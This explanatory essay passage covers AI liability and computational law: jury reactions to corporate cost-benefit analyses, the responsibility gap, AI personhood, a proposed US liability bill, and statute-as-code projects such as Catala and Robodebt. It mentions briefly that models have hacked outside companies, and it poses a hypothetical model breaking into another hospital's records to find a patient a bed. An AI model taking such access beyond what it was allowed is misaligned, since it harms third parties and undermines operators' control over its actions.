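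American courts generally treat compliance with regulations as evidence of care, but a jury may still find it insufficient. The main exception comes from federal law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full premarket approval of a medical device blocks most state-law claims about its safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had held that the easier clearance procedure, for devices similar to ones already on sale, generally does not. Most AI medical devices go through the easier procedure.

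Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would shield developers from certain lawsuits if they disclose how their systems work. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, a physician who misreads an AI-generated treatment plan would remain liable. That is fair if the doctor misread a correct plan, but much less fair if the doctor followed a ranking whose weights nobody at the hospital had seen. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose organisation advised on the draft and tentatively endorsed it, objected that a company could accept liability and keep its specifications secret.

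### Whether writing down a trade-off increases exposure

Company lawyers have reason to fear a document that puts a dollar value on a life. In 1973 Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors, estimated that fuel-fed fires in the company's cars killed up to 500 people a year. He valued each life at $200,000, divided the total by 41 million cars, and got about $2.40 per car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages (money awarded beyond compensation to punish the defendant) over severe burns suffered in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The judge later cut this to about $1.1 billion.

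The verdict prompted an experiment by Viscusi (2000), reported in *Corporate Risk Analysis*. He gave almost 500 jury-eligible people a description of a car accident. The versions differed in whether and how the company had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the risk. Such analyses made punitive damages more frequent overall, and even a sound analysis did not make them less likely. Companies that valued life more highly faced larger awards. Viscusi suggests that jurors use the company's figure as an anchor, a starting point from which they work out a penalty large enough to hurt the company. A company that follows the regulator's method but places a higher value on life may therefore pay more in damages.

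In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun found this unsurprising after the scandal over the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end collisions. Many people believed Ford had rejected an $11 improvement because paying for the deaths was cheaper. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz later showed that Ford had written the notorious memo behind this story for a regulator, about cars that roll over, but jurors remember the popular version.

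The experiment is limited because participants answered a survey about an invented case, whereas real jurors hear witnesses, argue with one another and know that a real company will pay. In a follow-up, *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi again found that mock jurors punish companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the award depended on how the lawyers presented the analysis. Viscusi also found, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, that state judges made fewer errors about risk than the citizens did. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert rejected a related study by Viscusi and Reid Hastie as a basis for reforming the jury system.

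A triage table also differs from the General Motors memo because it weighs lives against other lives rather than against money. In 2000, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital director who had to choose between saving a child and saving the hospital a million dollars. People thought worse of him the longer he took to decide, but when the choice was between two children, they thought better of him for taking longer. A record that weighs Marta's chances against Jon's should therefore cause less outrage than one that weighs her life against the price of another bed.

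Keeping no record is a poor defence, because an expert witness can recover the weights from the software. The AI Act will also require this documentation for high-risk systems, and an EU court may presume that a product is defective if its developer cannot produce evidence. Most EU countries do not award punitive damages and leave civil cases to judges, so Viscusi's results are a weak reason to avoid keeping records there. The risk is real in the United States, but a hospital that tested several sets of weights and recorded why it rejected the others can answer a charge of recklessness much better than one that never considered alternatives.

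### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could control it and foresee its behaviour. A machine that learns from experience follows rules its makers never wrote, and they may be unable to predict what it will do. It would be unjust to blame them for its behaviour and pointless to blame the machine, so nobody is responsible.

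Critics answer that the makers can be blamed for choosing to release a machine they could not predict. A dog owner can likewise be responsible for a bite they did not foresee. The philosopher Deborah Johnson adds that whether a gap appears depends on how people decide to assign responsibility, which the technology does not determine.

The law can also make someone pay without blaming them. Employers pay for their employees' mistakes, and manufacturers pay for defects they could not have found even with care, although EU law lets countries excuse defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. Strict liability closes much of the gap in compensation, but it does not establish who was to blame. Marta's parents may want someone to admit that the weights were wrong, and an insurer can pay them without admitting that.

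Matthias's argument is weak if someone wrote the weights by hand, because anyone could have predicted what 10/90 would do to patients like Marta. It is stronger if an algorithm learned those weights from past admissions, but even then somebody decided to use them without testing the result.

John Danaher, another philosopher, thinks some gaps may be welcome. If every option is terrible, handing the choice to a machine could spare a doctor the burden of making it. The idea is appealing in the case of Jon's death, where nobody did anything wrong. But it would be a bad reason to leave the weights unexamined, since the doctor is spared only the single decision, and the hospital still has to adopt a rule for all such decisions.

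### Why nobody can sue the software

A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans and companies are legal persons, but AI systems are not. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a special status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the Commission did not take up the idea. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood.

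Supporters of legal personhood for AI systems point out that companies do not have minds either, and that a system with its own insurance could pay victims promptly. But the same insurance can directly cover the system's developer or a hospital using it. Legal personhood would mainly help a company that wanted to shift its liabilities to a program with no assets. Air Canada tried something similar in 2024, when it suggested that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about a discount for bereaved travellers. A Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay.

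An AI system is not a legal person, so it also has no intent for a court to examine. Intent matters for many crimes, for some civil wrongs and often for punitive damages. The triage program ranked Jon first because of a calculation, and it makes little sense to ask whether it wanted Marta to die. Courts therefore look at the intent of the people involved. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price during a fault on an exchange. Singapore's highest court examined what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the program.

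This method suits hand-written weights. If the hospital's committee knew that a 10/90 weighting would cost lives and adopted it to improve the unit's survival statistics, its minutes may prove recklessness. If a language model produces the ranking, perhaps no one had any intention about Marta's case or about patients like her. The people who trained the model knew only that it would sometimes be wrong.

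### The SAFE AI Act draft

American lawmakers have proposed several ways to hold developers responsible for such behaviour, partly because models have hacked outside companies. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Trump administration also supports using liability to enforce AI safety, although Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who will pay.

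The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the broader safety proposals. Its sponsors, two Democrats (Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer) and one Republican (Celeste Maloy), published a discussion draft on 2 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also set government safety standards for models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that violations would carry civil penalties and that states could adopt stronger protections. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months.

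Under liability for unintended actions, victims would not have to prove anyone's intent. This would suit cases where a frontier model, one of the most advanced general-purpose systems, misread Marta's blood test or broke into another hospital's records to find her a bed. It suits a bad value choice much less well, because a model that ranks patients by the 10/90 weights it was given does what someone intended. Marta's family would still have to prove that the weights were chosen negligently or were a defective design.

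## Can legal rules be written so that a machine can apply them?

Computers can apply legal rules themselves, and governments rely on them to do so for taxes and benefits. This works best when the law sets out a calculation based on clear facts. It is harder when a rule contains a vague word or leaves a choice to an official.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

In July and August 1983, a student named Fariba Sadri translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without expert legal help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the result. The Act was new and courts had not yet interpreted it, so the team could work from the text alone.

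Section 1(1) makes a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force a citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent is a British citizen or settled in the country. As a program, this becomes a conclusion with a list of conditions: x is a British citizen if x was born in the UK, on a date after the Act came into force, and x has a parent who qualified on that date. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards, looking for a rule with that conclusion and then trying to establish each condition by using other rules, looking up facts or asking the user. It can then list the rules it used.

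This first version soon needed revision. Section 1(3) entitles some people who are not citizens under the first two subsections to register as citizens, so the program had to record when and under which subsection each person became a citizen. Under section 47, a child can become legitimate when the parents marry, so "x is a parent of y" had to become "x is a parent of y on date z", and every rule that mentioned parents had to change. Sergot and colleagues saw no alternative to such trial and error with existing legislation. They estimated that the complete Act came to about 500 rules, of which their small computer could run about 150.

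The Act also contains vague phrases, such as "good character". The program assumes that these conditions are met and gives a qualified answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. The team treated discretion similarly. One clause lets the minister extend a time limit from twelve months to six years in special circumstances, so they wrote one rule for the normal limit and another that applies only if the minister extends it.

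COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, objects in its review *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* that users must interpret the vague terms themselves, although only courts and tribunals can settle what they mean. This is a danger for an applicant who uses the program at home, but less of a problem for an official who has to assess good character anyway and whose decision a court can review.

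### When a missing fact counts as false

Statutes often state a general rule first and list the exceptions later. Programs handle this with default reasoning, which applies the general rule unless there is evidence of an exception. A new fact can therefore overturn an earlier conclusion.

The usual technique is negation as failure, in which the program treats a statement as false unless it can prove the statement. This makes sense for most exceptions, because an official who has no evidence that an applicant is excluded should not exclude her.

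Negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if the program cannot prove it, gives the wrong result for abandoned babies. Section 1(2) of the British Nationality Act 1981 treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot prove that either of them qualifies. It therefore concludes that neither does and that the baby is not a citizen, which is the opposite of the Act's intended result. The program needs to distinguish between having no proof that a parent qualifies and having proof that neither does. Sergot and colleagues solved the problem by having the program ask the user for proof that neither parent qualifies.

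They also had to decide when such a baby becomes a citizen. The Act suggests the time of birth, but since nobody may know that date, the program uses the day someone found the baby. That choice is sensible, but it is a legal interpretation made by programmers. They also noticed that the Act makes no provision for parents who turn up later and prove not to qualify.

### Duties that arise when someone breaks another duty

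The citizenship rules mostly define a status. Logicians use deontic logic, which is built on obligation, to represent rules about what people must do. An act is forbidden if there is an obligation not to do it, and permitted if there is no such obligation. So anything that no rule forbids is permitted. This is roughly right for private citizens but not for public authorities.

The standard version of this logic fails on something as ordinary as a library fine:

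1. You ought to return the book on time.
2. It ought to be that if you return it on time, you pay no fine.
3. If you do not return it on time, you ought to pay a fine.
4. You do not return it on time.

The first two sentences imply that you ought not to pay a fine, while the last two imply that you ought to. Standard deontic logic does not allow contradictory obligations, so it treats the four sentences as inconsistent, although there is nothing wrong with the library's rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* derives the same contradiction from a broken promise. Allowing contradictory obligations does not help, because in the usual systems a single conflict makes every act both obligatory and forbidden. The problem matters for law because duties to pay compensation, penalties and late fees all arise when someone breaks another duty.

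Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, propose writing obligations as constraints, which rule out situations but do not prove facts. The program drops a constraint once it has proof that someone has broken it. When a borrowed book is late, the program drops the duty to return it on time and keeps only the duty to pay, which avoids a contradiction.

The drawback of this solution is that, before anyone knows whether the book will be late, the program accepts both a punctual return without a fine and a late return with one, and does not rank the first above the second. It therefore treats the fine as the price of returning the book late. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) instead uses constraints that a program may break for a penalty. One of its test cases is a rule that there must be no fence, but that any fence must be white.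 With suitable penalties, the program ranks no fence first, a white fence second and a green one last, as a planning officer would.

### How s(LAW) represents Madrid's admission rules

Arias and colleagues' program for the Madrid school rules, s(LAW), runs on s(CASP), the same logic system that Gupta and colleagues use. The system has separate symbols for "not proved" and "proved false".

Requirements are the simplest part. Separate rules with the same conclusion mean "or", and a comma within a rule means "and". In the program, a pupil needs one item from a common list (a large family, a minimum-income benefit, or a disability in the family) and one from a specific list (a sibling at the school, a parent who works there, a relative who once attended, or a home or workplace nearby).

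The program then checks for exceptions by negation as failure. Its only exception is that pupils from non-bilingual schools who want to join a bilingual section need an English certificate, at level B1 for the first two years of compulsory secondary school and B2 for the last two.

Ambiguity, such as the undefined exception for force majeure in Madrid's proximity rule, needs a different technique. *Modeling Administrative Discretion Using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues, 2022) sets out this rule in four lines, where `:-` means "if".

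| Code | Translation |
|---|---|
| `school_proximity :- same_education_district.` | The school is near if it is in the same district as the home or workplace. |
| `school_proximity :- not same_education_district, force_majeure.` | It also counts as near if it is in another district and there is force majeure. |
| `force_majeure :- not n_force_majeure.` | There is force majeure unless we assume there is none. |
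| `n_force_majeure :- not force_majeure.` | There is none unless we assume there is. |

The last two lines are deliberately circular. Nothing in the program proves or disproves force majeure, so there are two consistent possibilities, which logicians call models, one where force majeure applies and one where it doesn't. The program works through both and marks any conclusion that depends on an assumption about force majeure. An ordinary program in Prolog, the language used for the nationality project, computes only one model, so the programmer has to choose an interpretation in advance.

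Arias and colleagues use the same technique for discretion and for missing information. If a school may add its own criterion, it does so in one model and not in the other. If nobody knows whether a family's certificate is valid, the program tries both possibilities. The number of models can grow quickly, since ten independent open questions give 1,024 combinations. An official would not want to read them all, but could usefully ask which missing document would change the result.

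### Six invented pupils

Arias and colleagues tested the program on six fictional pupils. All of them come from non-bilingual schools and want to join a bilingual section.

| Pupil | Main facts | Place? | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large family, benefit, sibling, same district, English certificate | Yes | No assumption |
| 2 | As pupil 1, but no certificate | No | The language exception |
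| 3 | Large family, benefit and certificate, but no sibling and another district | Yes | Force majeure |
| 4 | Sibling and same district; benefit and certificate unknown | Yes | The family receives the benefit and the pupil has the certificate |
| 5 | Foreign pupil who meets no other criterion | Yes | The school favours foreign pupils |
| 6 | Member of an ethnic group that the school favours | No | The school's criterion is unlawful |

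Pupil 3 gets no place if there is no force majeure, and pupil 4 gets none if the family does not receive the benefit. The program can explain refusals as well as admissions. For pupil 4, it lists the missing benefit among its reasons, which would help the parents see what to send.

The programmers did most of the legal reasoning behind the refusal of pupil 6 before the program ran. The program accepts a school's own criterion only if it serves the purpose of the procedure and the program cannot prove that it is unlawful. The programmers entered as facts that favouring this ethnic group promotes diversity and that it discriminates by race. Another rule makes racial discrimination unlawful, so the program rejects the criterion. If they had forgotten to enter the fact about discrimination, the program would have found no proof of illegality and given pupil 6 a place. Under negation as failure,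 the program treats a school's criterion as lawful unless it can prove otherwise, which is a risky default in discrimination law.

The foreign pupils benefit from this default because nobody entered an objection to their criterion, so the program accepts it. A court might find an objection in the catch-all part of Article 84's ban on discrimination.

The six cases show that the method can express exceptions, open questions and a school's discretion in one program, and give readable reasons. They do not show how often it decides correctly. The researchers wrote the rules and invented the pupils, and they did not compare the results with real decisions. The test varies seven facts about each pupil, and six cases cover few of the possible combinations. There are 128 if every fact is known, and 2,187 if a fact can also be unknown.

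The printed rules also give some odd results. Pupil 2, who has a sibling at the school and lives nearby, is denied a place because the child has no English certificate. Pupil 5 has no certificate either, but gets a place because the code lets the school's own criterion override the language exception. In Madrid's current table, that criterion is worth three points out of about a hundred. The program assigns no points, so it cannot rank children competing for the last place. Arias and colleagues plan to add the scores. A more convincing test would then be to run a past year's applications through the program and have lawyers examine every difference from the official result.

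### Catala and the tax on a house sale

Researchers in France designed the programming language Catala for laws that are mostly calculations, such as those on taxes and family benefits. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) explain that each paragraph of a statute gets its own piece of code, which stays close to the legal text so that a lawyer can compare the two. Lawyers helped design the syntax and preferred long keywords to the compact symbols that programmers like.

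The main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts some of the profit when people sell their home. Paragraph (a) grants the exemption to sellers who owned and lived in the home for at least two of the past five years. The $250,000 limit appears only in paragraph (b), followed by a higher limit for some couples and an exclusion for people who recently used the exemption.

| Seller | Exempt | Taxable |
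|---|---|---|
| Single person | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| Couple filing jointly who meet all the conditions | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| The same couple, if one spouse used the exemption on another home a year ago | $250,000 | $350,000 |

A programmer who stopped reading after paragraph (a) would exempt the whole $600,000. In most languages, programmers list the special cases first and the general case last, so they have to reverse the statute's order. Catala is built on prioritised default logic, which lets them keep that order as written. A default has the form a : b / c, meaning that c follows if a holds and nothing known contradicts b. An order of priority determines which default takes precedence when several apply.

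Merigoux and colleagues proved the core steps of Catala's compiler, which turns source code into a form that a computer can run, correct. The proof rules out a class of errors, but not a programmer's misreading of the statute. When they translated the rules for French family benefits into Catala, they found a bug in the government's software, which is good evidence that the method is useful.

Even this kind of law requires some interpretation. Catala counts durations in days, so somebody has to decide whether "two years" means 730 days or, when it includes a leap year, 731. Under a US Treasury regulation, either 24 full months or 730 days is enough, but a programmer who had only the statute would have to guess.

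The Catala project still combines computing and law. Its leaders include the computer scientist Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner, a lecturer in private law, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026).

### A traffic rule in temporal logic

Traffic rules concern what happens over time, so engineers often write them in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "within the last three seconds". In 2020, Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich formalised German motorway rules this way, drawing on the traffic code, an international convention and court decisions.

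One of these rules requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to stop even if it brakes suddenly. In simplified form, it becomes:

always (other vehicle ahead in the same lane, and it has not just cut in → distance ≥ d)

The rule needs an exception for when another vehicle cuts in, because the driver behind cannot restore the gap instantly. The safe distance is d = v × t + v²/2a − w²/2b, where v is the speed of the vehicle behind, t its reaction time and a its braking power, and w and b are the speed and braking power of the vehicle ahead.

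If both vehicles are travelling at 130 km/h and brake equally well, the last two terms cancel out and only the reaction time matters. With a reaction time of one second, the safe distance is about 36 metres. With 0.3 seconds, which a computer might manage, it is about 11 metres. But German police can fine a driver at this speed for following at less than 32.5 metres, so the owner of an automated car that satisfies the formula could still be fined. The sentence that the engineers set out to formalise specifies neither a reaction time nor a distance in metres.

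Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. This shows that a computer can apply the formulas to real traffic and find the moment a driver broke a rule. Whether a court would agree that the driver broke the law depends on the chosen reaction time and braking power.

A car on the road also has a harder task than a program that checks recordings, because it has to choose whether to comply with a rule. Ceci and Bianculli, in *Beyond the Digital Judge*, observe that research on legal reasoning concentrates on judging conduct afterwards and neglects this choice. Their example is a bus passenger who faces a €10 fine and a 10% chance of an inspection. The expected fine is €1, so a passenger who cares only about money won't buy a ticket that costs more than that. No regulator would want a car to reason like this. But a car that can never cross a solid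 line will wait indefinitely behind a broken-down lorry, so its designers have to specify which breaches are acceptable and why.

### Language models as translators

Translating a single section of tax law into code by hand takes hours, and the French tax code has about 3,500 pages. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, tested whether language models could write the code in the programming language Catala. They collected 591 provisions that people had already translated, on subjects such as housing benefit and inheritance, and kept 89 for the test. They report that the models did about as well as models do in other programming languages.

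Most of the measures compare the characters, meaning or structure of the model's code with those of the human-written version. One checks whether the syntax is valid. None involves running the program on a family's circumstances to see whether it calculates the right benefit, partly because few suitable tests exist for Catala.

In one printed example, the human version applies a housing benefit figure of €8,181 from 1 January 2023 until the end of September, while the model's version applies it until the end of December. The two extracts are otherwise identical, so a similarity measure would rate the translation highly, even though the program would use the wrong figure for three months. If another rule starts on 1 October, Catala should detect that the two overlap, but the error could go unnoticed if nobody has written that rule yet.

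An earlier study gives something closer to an error rate. In 2023, Samyar Janatian and colleagues had GPT-4 turn legislation into question-and-answer paths for a legal help tool. In a blind comparison, reviewers rated 60% of these paths as good as or better than ones made by people. The other 40% were not necessarily wrong in law, because the reviewers were judging overall quality.

Today's models are much better at programming than those in either study, so these results probably understate what is now possible. Their code still needs to be checked, and a sensible way to do this is for lawyers to write test cases from the statute before they see the code, especially for dates, exceptions and amounts just above or below a threshold. Models can also answer legal questions directly from the text without producing code, which raises different problems.

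### Hart and the limits of words

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that legal words have an open texture. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor. No legislature can foresee every such case, so someone has to decide the doubtful ones when they arise. A programmer who defines "vehicle" exhaustively decides these cases before seeing them.

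Defenders of formal rules can answer that most cases are clear, and that a program can refer doubtful ones to a person. Sergot's program does this for "good character", and s(LAW) does it for force majeure. This is a good answer as long as the programmer knows which words will make cases doubtful.

Sometimes nobody recognizes in advance that a case will be hard. Hart's critic Lon Fuller imagined a park that bans vehicles, where local patriots want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, so a program would have no reason to refer the case to anyone, but banning it would do little to protect people out for a walk. A park keeper would probably notice this. A system that applies rules automatically therefore needs some way for people to raise cases that its designers thought were easy.

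### Hildebrandt and code-driven law

Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher who led the COHUBICOL project, worries about replacing written rules with code. People can argue about what a written rule means before anyone applies it. In what Hildebrandt calls code-driven law, the program both contains the rule and carries it out, so the programmer's interpretation takes effect immediately and stays fixed while society changes.

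A related objection, in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022), is that programmers who translate law into code choose one contestable reading over others, perhaps without realising it. For example, the reaction time used to calculate an automated car's safe distance determines how close the car may legally drive, even though it looks like an engineering parameter.

The usual reply is that the statute remains the law, and a court can overrule the program. Programmers can also update code, sometimes faster than a parliament can amend an Act. Writing rules formally can also improve the statute's wording. When Sergot's team showed its program to Home Office officials in January 1984, they suggested that such a program could help draft legislation. A ministry that had tested the rule on abandoned babies before enactment might have noticed that it did not cover cases where the parents are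 found later.

This reply is convincing for programs that help with drafting or advise an official. It is weaker for programs that decide thousands of cases, because few people appeal. For those who don't, the program's interpretation is the law in practice, even if a court would reject it. Publishing the code helps, as the Spanish case about electricity discounts showed, but someone still has to find the error and have the time and money to challenge it.

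### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a calculation that the statute did not permit. From 2015, the government compared benefit recipients' reported income with their annual income in tax records. Under Australian law, these benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax records often did not show when people had earned the income, so the system divided it evenly across fortnights.

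Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. (These figures are invented.) She earns nothing while on the benefit, so she is entitled to every payment. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 in earnings over 26 fortnights and makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 in each. On that basis she was entitled to only A$50 a fortnight, so she appears to owe A$5,850 for the 13 fortnights she received the benefit.

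The debt does not exist, even though the arithmetic is correct. People often had to find payslips several years old to disprove it. Officials had used averaging before, but the new system removed most of the human checks and sent out far more demands.

In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was not valid. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund the money and pay A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission, an official public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

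A program that followed the statute faithfully could not have calculated these debts from annual figures, because it would have needed each fortnight's income. If the code had been written beside the legal text, as in Catala, a reviewer could have seen that one paragraph of the statute required information the program did not have. But government lawyers had already warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law.

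## Can we measure how well a law serves a value?

A program can apply a rule correctly even when the rule does little to serve the value behind it. Researchers in value-aware AI have therefore tried to score the rules. They simulate what happens under a rule, measure how well the result serves a value such as equality, and do the same for an alternative rule. The published simulations are small and are presented as illustrations or proofs of concept.

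### How the score works

In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) treat a value as a preference between states of the world. Someone who values equality between women and men prefers a world in which both earn the same. A norm changes which states people reach. A 20% income tax, for example, leaves an employee with less money on payday. The norm is aligned with a value to the degree that it leads to states that are better by that value:

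Algn(n, v) = Σ Prf(s, s′) / Σ L(p)

Here n is the norm and v is the value. A path p is a possible sequence of steps while the norm is in force, each taking the world from a state s to a state s′, and L(p) is the number of steps. Prf(s, s′) measures, from −1 to 1, how much better s′ is than s with respect to v, and it is negative if s′ is worse. The upper sum adds Prf over every step of every path, and the lower sum adds up the path lengths, so the score is the average improvement per step. The preferences belong to a particular person or program, so someone with a different idea of equality will get a different score. There are usually too many paths to list, so a computer samples some at random.

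Suppose a village has ten households, and its council is considering two taxes. Rule A takes €20,000 from the one rich household and divides it among the five middle ones. Rule B takes €2,000 from each middle household and divides the €10,000 among the four poor ones. Let Prf be the fall in the Gini index. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Each poor household | Each middle household | Rich household | Gini index | Score |
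|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | €5,000 | €20,000 | €80,000 | 0.450 | |
| Rule A | €5,000 | €24,000 | €60,000 | 0.390 | 0.060 |
| Rule B | €7,500 | €18,000 | €80,000 | 0.405 | 0.045 |

Each rule has a single path with a single step, and Rule A lowers the index more. But if the rich household might move its money abroad and pay nothing, Rule A has two paths, one that lowers the index by 0.06 and one that leaves it unchanged. Its average reduction is then 0.03, which is less than Rule B's.

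The formula gives both paths equal weight, as if the household evaded the tax half the time. But Rule A is better whenever the household is more than 75% likely to pay. Sierra and colleagues use equal weights for simplicity and suggest using real probabilities where somebody knows them. Such a score therefore depends on a forecast of how people will behave, which the two sides of a tax debate often disagree about.

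Sierra and colleagues' own test uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, they gain 6 points each, and if both defect, they gain 3 each. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other gains nothing. The test compared no tax, a tax of one third, and an incremental tax that takes 3 points from a gain of 6 and 5 points from a gain of 9. When one player always made the same choice and the other chose at random, the incremental tax was best for somebody who simply wants equal gains. For somebody who wants equality only if they lose nothing by it, the three options mostly did equally well.

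The incremental tax also leaves two cooperators with 3 points each, the same as two defectors get, so it removes the reward for cooperating. The equality score does not measure this. Real taxpayers would respond to the lost reward, but the simulated players do not because their choices are fixed or random.

### Searching for the best tax

*Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, by Montes and Sierra (2022), reverses the procedure. The designer supplies the value, and a program searches for the norms that serve it best. Researchers call this search norm synthesis.

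The simulated society has 200 members with random wealth between 0 and 100, and ten of them always try to evade tax. The program can adjust four norms: the tax rates for five wealth groups, how the collected money is divided among the groups after it has grown by 5%, the chance of catching an evader (at most 50%), and the fine. Montes and Sierra score only the state at the end of ten rounds. Equality is 1 minus twice the Gini index. Fairness means that evaders end up poor, so it is twice the share of evaders who are in the poorest fifth, minus 1. Both scores run from −1 to 1.

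A genetic algorithm searches for tax systems that score well. It starts with 100 random systems, estimates each one's score from 500 simulated runs, and combines the figures of the better systems into new ones. It repeats the scoring and combining until it finds a very good system or stops making progress.

| What the program maximised | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting state) | 0.34 | −0.59 |
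| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| A combined score, high only if both are high | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Whichever of the two is lower | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The search works, reaching an equality score of 0.95, which means a Gini index of 0.025, but the tax systems it finds have side effects. Under the system best for equality, most evaders finish among the richest people. The system best for fairness takes 72% of the second-richest group's wealth in every round and impoverishes many honest taxpayers, partly because it returns the money unevenly. Spain's constitution forbids confiscatory taxes, so a Spanish legislator would have to give the program that limit separately.

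Montes and Sierra then use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of teamwork, to measure how much each norm contributed. Suppose a tax alone improves a score by 0.4, a fine alone has no effect, and the two together improve it by 0.6. If the tax comes first, it adds 0.4 and the fine adds 0.2. If the fine comes first, it adds nothing and the tax adds 0.6. Averaging over both orders gives the tax 0.5 and the fine 0.1.

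For equality, tax collection accounted for 0.50 of the total improvement of 0.61, and paying the money back accounted for only 0.03. To calculate these figures, the program "removes" each norm in turn, and removing the payback norm means giving each wealth group an equal fifth of the fund. The 0.03 is therefore the gain over equal shares, not over keeping the money, so it doesn't show that how the state spends the money hardly matters. For fairness, payback, detection and fines each accounted for between 0.42 and 0.46, and tax collection accounted for 0.19.

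Montes and Sierra state that the model does not represent real tax policy. Nobody in it works less, moves away or stops evading taxes because of the rules.

### Policies that disadvantage the poor

*Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?*, by Aguilera, Montes and colleagues (2024), comes closer to real law. It studies aporophobia, the philosopher Adela Cortina's word for the rejection of poor people. The researchers took six policies from Spanish and local rules, some in force and some under discussion. Organisations that work with homeless people helped them decide which policies discriminate against the poor.

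The researchers simulated 100 residents of four Barcelona districts for four months, with incomes, rents and ages drawn from city data. After work, each resident did whatever best met their most urgent needs, such as food, shelter or company. They ran all 64 combinations of the six policies ten times each and measured the Gini index of wealth at the end.

| Policy | Discriminatory? | Effect on the Gini index by itself |
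|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefit | No | Lower |
| Minimum income for people with no money | No | About 3.5% higher |
| Housing for homeless people | No | About 3.5% higher |
| Fine for sleeping on the street or a minor crime | Yes | About 3.5% higher |
| Prison for those who cannot pay the fine | Yes | 18.3% higher |
| Eviction after bankruptcy | Yes | 4.7% higher |

Together, the three discriminatory policies raised the index by 20.8%, and the other three lowered it by 18.8%. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that discrimination against the poor is associated with greater inequality.

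The results for single policies support this less well. Two of the three helpful policies raised inequality by about as much as the fine did. Runs with identical policies normally vary by roughly 3.5%, so a change of that size may be chance. Most of the pattern comes from two policies, unemployment benefit and prison. The simulation also assumes perfect enforcement, and nobody compared its output with what happened in Barcelona.

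The Gini index used here covers only money, so it doesn't count the benefit of having a home. Without the housing policy, 28% of the bankrupt residents were homeless, and with it, none were. A city that relied on this score would still have no reason to house anyone. Aguilera and colleagues plan to add homelessness and evictions as separate results. In *Barriers to Healthcare*, Aguilera, Curto and Osman (2025) acknowledge that the advice from such simulations can vary with the criteria for measuring inequity.

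### Madrid against Ceuta and Melilla

Madrid's school-admission rules would be a good test, because the rules differ elsewhere in Spain. In a 2023 account of work in progress, Arias and colleagues propose comparing Madrid's rules with those for Ceuta and Melilla, two Spanish cities on the African coast, to find out which better promote educational equality.

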